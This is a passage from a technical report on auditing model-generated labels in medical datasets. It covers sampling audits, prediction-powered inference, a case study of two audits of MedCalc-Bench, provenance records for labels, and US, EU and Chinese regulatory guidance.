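The team should also fix the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding labels to the sample until the result passes, it will accept too many bad batches.

A small audit also rejects many good batches. With a limit of 2% and a sample of 313, a batch with a true error rate of 1% has only a 39% chance of passing. A project that expects its labels to be only slightly better than the limit needs a larger sample, or it will spend time correcting labels that were already acceptable.

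Auditing each batch separately can reveal a bad batch that an overall error rate would hide. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) used this process for a dataset of damage to bridges and other structures. The team reviewed about 10% of each batch, with a limit of 10% error. Eight of the 15 batches failed the first review, with false positive rates of up to 49% and false negative rates of up to 42%. The supplier re-annotated or corrected those batches, and the team reviewed them again before accepting them. The accepted batches had an average false positive rate of about 3% and an average false negative rate of about 4%. A medical project would usually need a stricter limit, but it can use the same procedure, with a new random sample for each repeat audit.

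When labels arrive continuously, experts can audit a small random share of them. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) tests this on cell-type labels, using the experts' answers to adjust which labels the system accepts. The system's error rate moved towards the target even when experts reviewed only 1% of cases, but more slowly. One part of the theoretical error is proportional to √((1 − p)/(pN)), where p is the share reviewed and N is the number of cells. For the same N, this part is 3.3 times as large at 1% review as at 10%.

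### Repeating the audit after a change

An audit's results apply only to the labeller that was audited and the kind of data it labelled. In *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) recommend testing any change of model, prompt or output format on a retained set of cases. They also recommend comparing the old and new outputs, running the new version on a limited scale first, and keeping the old version available.

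Comparing the old and new versions' outputs can save much of the work of a new audit. If both versions label the same reports, only the labels that changed can alter the number of errors. Suppose 600 of 50,000 yes-or-no labels change, and experts check a random 150 of the changed labels. If the new label is right in 90 and the old one in 60, the new version has about 120 fewer errors, which lowers the error rate by 0.24 percentage points. The earlier audit's results for the unchanged labels still apply.

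This shortcut does not work for a new hospital, because no earlier audit covers its reports. A retained test set also becomes less useful if developers keep revising the prompt to fix the errors found on it.

### Prediction-powered inference

A project may also need to estimate a quantity such as the share of patients with a finding. Counting the model's labels gives a biased estimate, and using only a few hundred expert labels removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to combine the two that stays valid however inaccurate the model is.

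For a mean, the method takes the average model label and adds the average error that experts found:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x_j) + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))

The first sum covers N cases that only the model has labelled. The second covers n cases with both an expert label y and a model label f(x).

Suppose a hospital has 10,400 reports and wants to know how many describe a pleural effusion. Experts label a random 400 and find effusions in 92, or 23%. The model missed 20 of those and wrongly marked eight others. Among the remaining 10,000 reports, the model marks 1,800, or 18%. The estimate is

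0.18 + (20 − 8)/400 = 0.21

The variance of the combined estimate is the variance of the model labels divided by N, plus the variance of the errors divided by n. The resulting interval is 18.3% to 23.7%. The 400 expert labels alone would give about 19% to 27%, and experts would have to label roughly 940 reports to match the combined estimate's precision. The model labels alone would give a narrow interval of 17.2% to 18.8%, but it excludes the likely value.

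If the model is poor, the original method can produce a wider interval than the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model labels by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. Setting λ to 0 uses only the expert labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method.

How much work the method saves depends on the correlation between model and expert labels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when there are many more model labels than expert labels, the number of expert labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation. In a test on average blood pressure, predictions from age, weight and similar data had an R² of 0.26 and reduced the number of measurements needed from 187 to 142. In a test on melanoma, which was present in 1.8% of skin images, the number of labels needed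 fell only from 1,334 to 1,296. The best image model had an AUC of 0.83, but its R² was below 0.05.

This limits the method's value for estimating low error rates. A project could use an automatic error detector as the model and set y to 1 if an expert finds the label wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong, and the detector flags half of them along with 3% of the correct ones. R² is then 0.11, so the detector would reduce the expert's work by only about 11%.

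Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out three conditions for the basic method:

- The expert-labelled cases are a random sample of the same population as the rest. If experts choose them by outcome, for example by labelling more of the sick patients, the estimate can be wrong. When a project draws a stratified sample, it knows each case's chance of selection and can correct for it by weighting.
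- The model did not learn from the cases in the analysis. In a test on house prices, reusing the training data reduced the coverage of some 90% intervals to about 50%. If a project has no other data for training, it can use out-of-sample predictions, as confident learning does. For a commercial language model, developers may be unable to find out whether a public medical dataset was in its training data.
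- The model has the inputs it needs for every case. A labeller that reads the Impression section, for instance, cannot label reports without one unless the project has a method for the missing text.

A team can partly check the first condition by comparing the model's labels in the expert sample with those in the full dataset. In the chest X-ray study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o marked 68.8% of all 2,097 reports as diseased, but only 55.7% (117 of 210) of those in the validation sample. A random sample of that size would usually contain 132 to 157 such reports. The sample may have come from a different pool, or the labels from a different run. If the sample's error rates for positive and negative labels also apply to the full dataset, weighting them by the full dataset's label proportions raises the estimated accuracy from 92.9% to 94.2%.

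## A full audit of one dataset: MedCalc-Bench

Two independent audits of MedCalc-Bench, the medical calculation dataset by Khandekar and colleagues, appeared between December 2025 and March 2026. In the first, researchers recomputed the test labels and had physicians check some of the results. The second was a review of the code that calculated the answers. Both found many errors but reached different conclusions about what is wrong with the benchmark.

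### Where the labels came from

MedCalc-Bench originally had 10,053 training cases and 1,047 test cases. Each case consists of a patient note, a question asking for one medical value, and an answer. The questions cover 55 calculators that doctors often use, of which 36 apply an equation and 19 add up points. Khandekar and colleagues produced the labels in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 searched more than 180,000 public patient notes for ones that suited each calculator.
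2. GPT-4 extracted the values that the calculator needed.
3. One person with a medical background checked and corrected those values.
4. A script applied the formula and wrote out the answer with an explanation.

The search found usable notes for only 34 calculators. For the other 21, the team generated notes from templates or wrote them by hand.

For most equation questions, a model's answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label, while point scores and dates must match exactly. GPT-4 did best of the eight models in the original tests, answering 50.9% of questions correctly.

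Khandekar and colleagues list the use of a single reviewer as a limitation, because people can disagree about descriptive values such as whether a patient has kidney disease. The reviewer also worked from GPT-4's suggestions and may have corrected too few of them. This review would not catch a faulty script in step 4, which could affect every case for its calculator.

### An auditor model examines the labels

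In the first phase of the first audit, researchers gave a language model the note, question, GPT-4's extracted values, answer and explanation for each test label. The model could also search the web for the scoring rules. Five copies of the model checked each label, and the researchers counted it as a likely error if at least four copies flagged it. They counted 279 test labels (26.6%) as likely errors, spread over 40 of the 55 calculators.

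A physician on the team reviewed seven flagged cases and agreed with the model on all of them. This is weak evidence that the model was right, because the physician chose the cases and read the model's criticism before judging them. Even in a random sample, agreement on all seven would be compatible with the model being wrong about a third of the time.

The flagged labels had three main kinds of error. One was a misread value. A question asked for a man's albumin-corrected anion gap, a blood measure that helps doctors find the cause of acid build-up:

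sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate) + 2.5 × (4 − albumin)

The note gives no albumin value, and GPT-4 seems to have used the man's haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, instead. The label was therefore 136 − (101 + 5) + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1), or −2.75. Without the albumin correction, the anion gap is 30, which is high. An albumin of 17.1 g/dL is physiologically impossible, so a range check would have caught the mistake.

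Other labels came from a wrong scoring rule. For example, the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's consciousness, counted one value twice, so the score was too high.

The third kind was a question with no valid answer. One asked for a woman's sodium level, corrected for high blood sugar. Her blood sugar was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, but the script applied the formula anyway and returned 139.392. The albumin question also has no answer, because the note lacks a value the formula needs. Both should have had the label "cannot be determined".

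### Five agents recompute the answers

Showing a model how a label was derived may bias it toward accepting that label, so in the second phase the researchers gave five copies of one model only the note and the question. The copies could search for the formula and run code, and were told to answer "unknown" if the note clearly lacked a necessary value. The researchers accepted a new label if a large majority of the copies agreed. Three matching answers were enough only if a fourth was close to them.

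| Result | Test cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New label differs from the original by more than 5% | 220 | 21.0% |
| Agents agree that the question is unanswerable | 66 | 6.3% |
| New and original labels agree | 601 | 57.4% |
| Agents reach no consensus | 160 | 15.3% |
| Total | 1,047 | 100% |

The first two rows add up to 286 cases, or 27.3% of the test set. The researchers call this a minimum because it treats the 160 cases without a consensus as correctly labelled, although these are probably harder than average. If errors were as common among them as among the other 887, the overall error rate would be 32%. But the true rate could also be below 27.3%, because the agents' answer, rather than the label, may be wrong in some of the 286 cases.

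The researchers see the first phase's similar result (26.6%) as a consistency check. However, the two phases could have flagged different cases, and the language models in both could have made the same mistakes.

### Physicians recompute 50 disputed cases

In the third phase, physicians calculated their own answers for 50 of the 286 disputed cases, without seeing the existing labels. The new labels matched the physician's answer in 37 cases (74%, 95% interval 60 to 84%), and the original labels matched in 10 (20%, 95% interval 11 to 33%). In at least three cases, neither label matched.

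These percentages apply only to cases selected because their two labels conflicted, so the original labels were likely to score low.

If the 50 cases are typical of the 286, and both labels are right in all 601 cases where they agree, a rough estimate is that about 74% of the original labels and 92% of the new ones would be right across the 887 cases with a consensus. The true figures are probably lower, because no physician checked the 601 cases and both labels may be wrong in some of them.

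The physicians' answers also affect the 27.3% figure. If the original label is right in a fifth of the disputed cases, about 229 of the 286 are real errors, or 22% of the test set. Any errors among the other 761 cases would add to that.

Only one physician calculated each answer, and that physician may have been wrong in some of the 13 cases where the new label didn't match. Having a second physician calculate even part of the sample would have shown how often physicians make such errors.

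All five agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, so voting could not remove a mistake they all made. The researchers partly addressed this by correcting other cases with the same question when a physician's answer exposed a systematic mistake in how the agents applied a scoring rule.

The definition of a match may also make the new labels look more accurate than they are. According to the audit's methods, a whole-number score below 20 counts as a match if it is one point off, but MedCalc-Bench requires the exact score. Some of the 37 matches could therefore be wrong under the benchmark's rule.

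### Questions with more than one defensible answer

The physicians' comments suggest that many disagreements came from the questions. Patient notes often cover weeks or months, and the questions rarely specify which point in time to use. Khandekar and colleagues told GPT-4 to extract values from the first day of admission, but they acknowledge that this day is sometimes hard to identify.

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, the second audit, gives the example of a man whose creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient clinic and 2.0 mg/dL in an emergency department six days later. His creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, is 61 mL/min with the first value and 30 mL/min with the second. A model treated the clinic visit as his first admission, used the first value, and got the question wrong.

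Scoring rules can also change. To compare opioids, doctors convert each dose to an equivalent dose of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while current guidance multiplies them by 4.7. A daily dose of 70 mg is therefore equivalent to 840 mg of morphine under the older rule, which some states still appear to use, and 329 mg under the current one. The question has to specify the time and the version of the rule, because adding more agents or physicians wouldn't settle which answer is correct.

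### The effect on model scores

In February 2026, the researchers graded four leading models on the 887 cases that had received new labels. The models scored 62.5 to 69.4% against the original labels and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. A developer using the original benchmark would have seriously underestimated these models.

The size of the gap is less certain. A language model with web search and code execution produced the new labels, and the tested models had the same tools. If a tested model misread a rule the same way the labelling agents did, it received credit for a wrong answer. The 887 cases also exclude the 160 on which the agents couldn't agree.

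### How a label becomes a reward

Wrong labels can do further harm if developers train a model on them. The researchers tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to answer a question and a program scores its attempts. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For each training question, it wrote eight answers, and each answer earned a reward of

R = 0.1 × F + 0.9 × C

F is 1 if the program can read the answer and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the answer is within 5% of the label and 0 otherwise. The program then subtracts the average reward of the eight answers from each answer's reward. Training makes answers with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. A separate penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting version.

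Suppose the right score for a patient is 5 but the label is 4. The model answers 5 six times and 4 twice, always in a readable format.

| Model's answer | Reward if the label is 5 | Compared with average | Reward if the label is 4 | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (six times) | 1.0 | +0.225 | 0.1 | −0.225 |
| 4 (twice) | 0.1 | −0.675 | 1.0 | +0.675 |

The wrong label reverses the training signal, so the model becomes less likely to give the right answer.

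If none of the eight answers matches the label, they all earn 0.1 and the model learns nothing from their content. An absurd label such as −2.75 may therefore do little harm beyond wasting a question. A plausible wrong score is more dangerous because the model can learn the error, especially if a faulty script repeats it across many patients.

### Training the same model on both sets of labels

The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one on the original labels and one on the new ones, using the same 4,593 cases in the same order and with the same settings. Ranges in the table cover two settings for how randomly the model chose its words.

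| Test | Source of the correct answers | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed cases | Physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 |
| 887 test cases | New labels | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench 1.2 | Maintainers' revised labels | 62.9–63.0% | 63.1–64.1% | 0.2–1.1 |
| MedCalc-Bench-Verified | Maintainers' revised labels | 61.6–62.3% | 63.0–64.2% | 1.4–1.9 |
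| MedQA (multiple-choice questions) | Exam answers | 78.2% | 78.4–79.2% | 0.2–1.0 |

The score against the physicians' answers is the best evidence that the new labels improved training, because the physicians worked independently of both sets of labels. Before training, the model got 28% of these cases right. But the 13.5-point difference amounts to about seven questions, and the group was deliberately limited to cases where the two sets of labels conflict.

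The researchers give a 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points for the gain. The interval appears to reflect variation between saved versions of the two models during late training, all tested on the same 50 questions. If so, it understates how much the gain could vary with other questions or another training run. The researchers also tried nine combinations of settings on the 887 cases, and the new labels did better every time.

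The 8.7-point gain on the wider test set has a different weakness. The same process produced the training and test labels, so a model could score higher by learning the patterns in those labels, including their mistakes. The much smaller gains on the maintainers' revised versions are consistent with this explanation.

The researchers attribute those smaller gains to small models having difficulty transferring what they learn to other tasks. That could explain the smaller gain on MedQA, but both revised versions ask for the same kind of calculation as the training data. Gains on those versions may be smaller because the maintainers' labels follow different conventions or still contain some of the original errors. Better labels probably helped, but perhaps by much less than 8.7 points on new questions of the same kind.

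### The March 2026 audit

In the second audit, one researcher working with several language models compared the code for all 55 calculators with the clinical sources. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* lists 20 errors by type and describes another in the code for APACHE II, a score of how ill an intensive care patient is.

Some of these errors are small coding mistakes with large effects. The Charlson comorbidity index adds points for chronic diseases, and a misspelling ("liver_diease") removed the liver points from every patient who should have had them. The conversion factor for fentanyl patches was 0.13 where US guidance gives 2.4, which made the morphine equivalent 18 times too small. Other changes are updates, such as replacing the liver score MELD-Na with the newer MELD 3.0. A label based on MELD-Na isn't wrong if the question asks for that version.

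The researcher then tested whether models did better when the prompt included the calculator's formula, scoring rules and units. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, improved from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 questions from the maintainers' Verified version. GLM-4.7 improved from 36.0% to 85.5% on 275 of them.

Even with extra guidance, GLM-4.6V got 198 questions wrong. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, answered 140 of these correctly. The researcher attributed 29 of the remaining 58 errors to the model and 19 to the labels or the grading, and found the other 10 too ambiguous to judge.

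The second audit concludes that MedCalc-Bench mainly measures whether a model remembers formulas and can do precise arithmetic. Doctors look formulas up, so a model's failure to remember one is weak evidence about its clinical skill. The researcher recommends giving models the formula and grading the extracted values separately from the final answer. The first audit favors continued correction of the benchmark, but even perfect labels would not resolve this objection.

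The original results partly support the second audit. Khandekar and colleagues attributed 57% of GPT-4's errors to a wrong formula or rule when the prompt had no worked example, and 40% when it had one.

The high scores with the formula in the prompt don't show that the labels are right. The formulas came from the benchmark's own code, so a model could match a wrong label by following a wrong formula. The starting score of 51.9% is uncertain because GLM-4.6V could use Python and may have done some of the arithmetic with it.

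The audit's estimate that reading the notes accounts for only 3 to 5 points of the benchmark's difficulty is probably also too low. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separated reading from calculation. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each calculator, and a trained version of Qwen3-8B extracted the values. The system answered 86.7% of 1,100 questions correctly. Of its 146 errors, 80 (about 7% of all questions) came from extraction, though a larger extraction model might make fewer.

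Zhong and colleagues' experiment also suggests that "remembering the formula" partly means guessing the benchmark's conventions. They gave GPT-5.5's programs the correct values for every question. The programs it wrote without looking up the rules matched the benchmark's answers only 74% of the time. This rose to 95% when GPT-5.5 could look up the rules and test each program on eight training cases. The training cases can reveal which version of a rule the benchmark uses and how it rounds.

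Some conventions are debatable. One of the system's extraction errors concerned the HEART score of a man with diabetes and high blood pressure who took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The label of 5 depends on inferring from the drug that he has high cholesterol, a third risk factor that raises his score from 4. But doctors also prescribe such drugs to people with diabetes whose cholesterol is normal, so 4 is a reasonable answer from the same note.

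### Later versions of the benchmark

The maintainers released versions 1.1 and 1.2 of MedCalc-Bench in November 2025, a month before the first audit appeared. In December, they released a separate dataset, MedCalc-Bench-Verified. In their release notes, they mention fixing calculators and replacing unsuitable notes, but do not explain in detail how they chose or checked the new labels. By October 2026, MedCalc-Bench-Verified had reached version 1.0.7, with 10,538 training cases and 1,100 test cases.

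The choice of version can change a score more than the choice of model. When the first audit's researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same settings, it scored 62.6% on the original version and 80.5% on version 1.2. They estimate that about 70% of the test cases and annotations had changed, so the gain reflects different questions as well as better labels. Anthropic had published a score of 54.4% for the same model in January 2026 without naming the version, and the researchers concluded that it had probably used the original.

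Zhong and colleagues chose the Verified version because the audits had found errors in the original. But the 19 label or grading problems from March, including 10 in APACHE II, came from Verified, so small differences between models on it mean little. Their system scored 86.73%, compared with a published 86.24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lead of about five questions. If the maintainers have not fixed the 19 problems since March, those alone could reverse that lead.

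## Recording how each label was made

A user who doubts one of MedCalc-Bench's revised answers has to work it out again. A record of how each label was made would spare users that work. It would also let them find every label affected by the same fault and check whether a test set is independent of the models they want to test.

### What the record should contain

A later user first needs to know the label's source. If a model produced the label, the record should give the exact version, the prompt and the settings, because a provider can change the model behind a product name. If a person produced it, the record can use a code instead of their name, with a note of their role and experience.

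The record should also show whether a person checked the label and whether that person saw the model's suggestion first. "Human-verified" could mean that an expert labelled the case without seeing the model's suggestion or that a reviewer accepted the suggestion with little scrutiny, and these provide very different evidence that the label is correct.

Here is an invented record for one label:

| Field | Entry |
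|---|---|
| Case and finding | Study 20418, pleural effusion |
| Final label | Absent |
| Label definition | Version 3, from the Impression section of the report |
| Labeller | Model A, version of 10 March 2026, temperature 0 |
| Prompt | Version 7 |
| Original output | Absent, confidence 0.91 |
| Routing | Sent to a reviewer, confidence below 0.95 |
| Reviewer | R12, radiology resident, saw the suggestion first |
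| Change | None, after 11 seconds |
| Blind label | None |
| Audit | Batch 14 passed (2 errors in 313); this label not in the sample |
| Dataset version | 1.2 |

The model's original output needs its own field even when the reviewer changes nothing. Rerunning the model later is not a reliable way to recover it, because the output may differ or the provider may have withdrawn that version. The audit field must distinguish labels that an auditor read from labels that were only in a batch that passed the audit.

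The records need little storage, about 100 megabytes for 100,000 labels at roughly a kilobyte each. They can raise privacy concerns, because prompts may contain example reports from real patients, but a project can keep the full record internally and publish a version without those reports. If nobody knows how an older label was made, the accurate entry is "unknown".

### Tracing a fault

Suppose the team discovers that prompt version 7 told the model to ignore "trace" effusions, although the label definition counts them as present. The question is which labels the mistake could have affected. The team searches its 40,000 effusion labels for cases where this prompt returned "absent", and finds 9,800:

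| What happened next | Labels | Could the prompt have caused an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted automatically | 7,000 | Yes |
| Reviewer saw the suggestion | 2,500 | Yes, if the reviewer accepted it |
| Expert labelled the case blind | 300 | No |

At one minute per label, checking the first two groups takes about 158 hours, compared with 667 for the whole dataset. If the record showed only that a person had checked each label, the team might have wrongly treated the 2,500 reviewed labels as safe.

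The team can also use the blind labels to estimate how many of the automatically accepted labels are wrong. If the blind labels are a random sample and the experts found an effusion in 12 of the 300, about 4% of the accepted labels are wrong, or 280 (95% interval about 160 to 480). The team could then search the reports for "trace" and similar words, and check those reports first.

The dataset version shows which releases contain the faulty labels and which models were trained on them. Corrections should therefore go into a new version with a list of changes, and the old version should stay available so that others can reproduce earlier scores. Kulkarni and colleagues describe their annotation workflow for *AMPLIFAI* in detail but do not plan to maintain older versions.

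When a model drafts labels and then learns from the corrected ones, the record also needs to identify the model that drafted each label. In *AMPLIFAI*, the model trained on 20 cases drafted masks for roughly the next 80. A user who found a fault in that model would want to recheck those 80, but the datasheet does not describe a field that identifies them.

### Keeping test labels independent of the tested models

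Test labels should not come from the same model family as the models being tested, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. In an invented example, a labelling model produced yes-or-no labels for 1,000 test cases and got 80 wrong. Model A2 is a newer version of the labelling model, and model B is unrelated.

| | Model A2 | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 80 cases with wrong labels | 60 | 10 |
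| Errors on the other 920 cases | 40 | 70 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Score against the labels | 94% | 86% |

Model B is slightly better than A2 but scores eight points lower. The scoring counts 60 of A2's wrong answers as correct because they match wrong labels, and it marks 70 of B's right answers as wrong.

A model family includes other versions of the labeller, fine-tuned copies of it, and smaller models trained on its output. Using another company's model as the labeller, or having people correct the labels, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

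Accepting this risk is seldom justified for yes-or-no labels, because labelling 1,000 cases blind takes about 17 hours at one minute each. It is easier to justify for outlines, since outlining 25 structures in 1,000 scans would take about 2,500 to 5,600 hours at the pace of the *WORD* annotators.

If a project can't avoid using a related labeller, experts should label a random part of the test set blind. The project can then correct each model's score by the average difference, on those cases, between its score against the expert labels and its score against the labeller's labels, as in prediction-powered inference. With 300 blind cases in the example above, the expected correction for A2 is −4 points, plus or minus about 3. That is precise enough to reveal the bias, but not to reliably rank two models whose true accuracy differs by two points.

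Using an unrelated model to make a second set of labels is a check that takes less work. If the ranking changes with the labels, the test can't support a claim about which model is better. The project should also report results separately for models related to the one that made the labels. If some structures have original human outlines, the project can restrict the comparison to those structures, as Hémon and colleagues did.

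### US guidance

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The Federal Register notice (2025) describes it as neither final nor for implementation. The FDA had it on a lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was now one of the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

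In the draft, the FDA defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about each case. It recommends that a company applying to sell a device explain:

- how it established the reference standard, how uncertain that standard is, and how it handled equivocal or missing results;
- what information the clinicians received, how many there were, what qualifications they had and how much they disagreed;
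- what training and instructions the annotators received, and how the company settled disagreements;
- how it will deal with incorrect annotations, and how it controls dataset versions.

The FDA also recommends that annotators work without knowing one another's decisions, but the draft's section on data management does not mention model-generated labels. Two annotators who separately correct the same model's outline could meet the recommendation even if both leave the same error in place. A company that wants independent labels also has to hide the model's suggestion from the annotators.

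Some of this information could appear elsewhere in an application. The FDA asks companies to describe how they trained the model, including any semi-supervised or active learning, so a company that trained on pseudo-labels would have to mention the method. The draft's recommendation to explain synthetic data probably doesn't cover a model's label on a real patient's scan, because the FDA describes synthetic data as generally containing no real information about individuals.

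The advice on test data has a similar gap. The FDA recommends that test cases generally come from different sites than the development data, and that developers have no access to them. This prevents a model from being tested on patients whose data was used to develop it. But a company could still collect scans at a new hospital and label them with a model related to the one being tested, though the company would have trouble defending those labels as the best available truth.

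Even the final guidance will be advisory, and the binding US rules are more general, such as the duty to validate the design of certain devices. The FDA can still ask for more information when it reviews an application, and a company without labelling records may struggle to provide it.

### The EU AI Act and its dates

Article 10 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage their training, validation and test data appropriately, and it explicitly covers annotation and labelling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Act also lists labelling procedures in the technical documentation it requires.

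The article does not distinguish between human and model-generated labels. A provider may use either but must be able to justify the quality of the result. The article sets no maximum error rate and does not require review of individual labels, so an audit with a confidence interval would be useful evidence of compliance but is not legally required.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. (IVDs are in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests.) The 2028 date applies to medical devices that are high-risk because of the product rules, which generally means that an outside body must assess them before sale. For high-risk systems that the Act lists by use,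 the date is 2 December 2027, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

The date could become irrelevant for many devices. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a separate European Commission proposal to exempt medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission applies specific ones to them. The European Parliament sought a similar change during the Omnibus negotiations, but the final compromise left it out. A company planning a device for 2028 should therefore prepare for Article 10.

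### International principles and Chinese guidance

US, Canadian and British regulators published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in 2025. Both versions call for test data independent of the training data and for well-founded reference standards. They are voluntary and too general to determine how a project should check a model's labels.

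The most specific official text on model-generated labels is *人工智能医疗器械注册审查指导原则*, the Chinese regulator's guideline for registering AI medical devices. It permits automatic annotation software but requires an annotator to review the results before anyone uses them. The company also has to give the software's name, full version, manufacturer and operating environment, and show that the software is suitable for the task.

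Read literally, this rules out training on unchecked pseudo-labels, because the guideline's training, tuning and test sets all come from the same annotated database. But the guideline is not mandatory, and companies may use other methods if they justify them in detail. It also doesn't specify how the review should work, so a reviewer who accepted each suggestion after two seconds would still count as having reviewed them all.

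Newer Chinese texts do not yet fill that gap. In August 2026, a national ethics committee issued the Ministry of Science and Technology's guidance on AI medical imaging research, *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引*. It recommends uniform standards for segmentation and annotators' qualifications, as well as disclosure of synthetic data. But it defines synthetic data as artificial images, so its disclosure recommendation does not cover a model's label on a real image. The consultancy Cisema reports that a data annotation part of China's new national standard on AI medical devices is under development.

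| Text | Legal force | Model-generated labels |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Advice, not final | Not mentioned in the data management section |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Binding, for high-risk medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Covered by general duties on data and labelling |
| International principles | Advice | Covered by general advice on reference standards |
| Chinese registration guideline | Advice | Require human review and software details |

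### What journals ask for

These texts mostly don't cover research datasets that never become part of a commercial device, for which journals' reporting rules matter more. The best-known set of rules for medical imaging is the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM), which Mongan, Moy and Kahn published in 2020 and an expert panel updated in 2024. Authors who follow it define their reference standard, explain why they chose it, describe the annotators and their qualifications, and report how much the annotators disagreed.

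The 2020 explanation of CLAIM tells authors to name the software and version they used for manual, semi-automated or automated annotation, and to describe how they extracted any labels from reports. This is more useful to later users of the data than the FDA's draft, but it still produces one description for the whole dataset, so a reader may learn that radiologists corrected "some" masks but not which ones.

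Two related checklists, TRIPOD+AI for prediction models and STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy studies, include items on how the researchers determined the correct outcome or diagnosis. Journals can require a completed checklist before accepting a paper, but this does not guarantee that the paper contains enough detail to repeat the labelling.

There is little direct evidence on how often medical datasets disclose how their labels were made. Outside medicine, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger and colleagues, 2020) examined papers that trained classifiers on Twitter posts and found wide differences in whether they reported basic facts about how people labelled the data. In pathology, *人工智能辅助病理图像标注的标准化建设* (赖, 杨 and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the lack of a unified annotation standard leads to large differences between datasets and limits their reuse. Neither paper gives a disclosure rate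 for model-generated medical labels. Anyone reusing a dataset should therefore ask its developers for the records of a few dozen random labels before relying on the published description.
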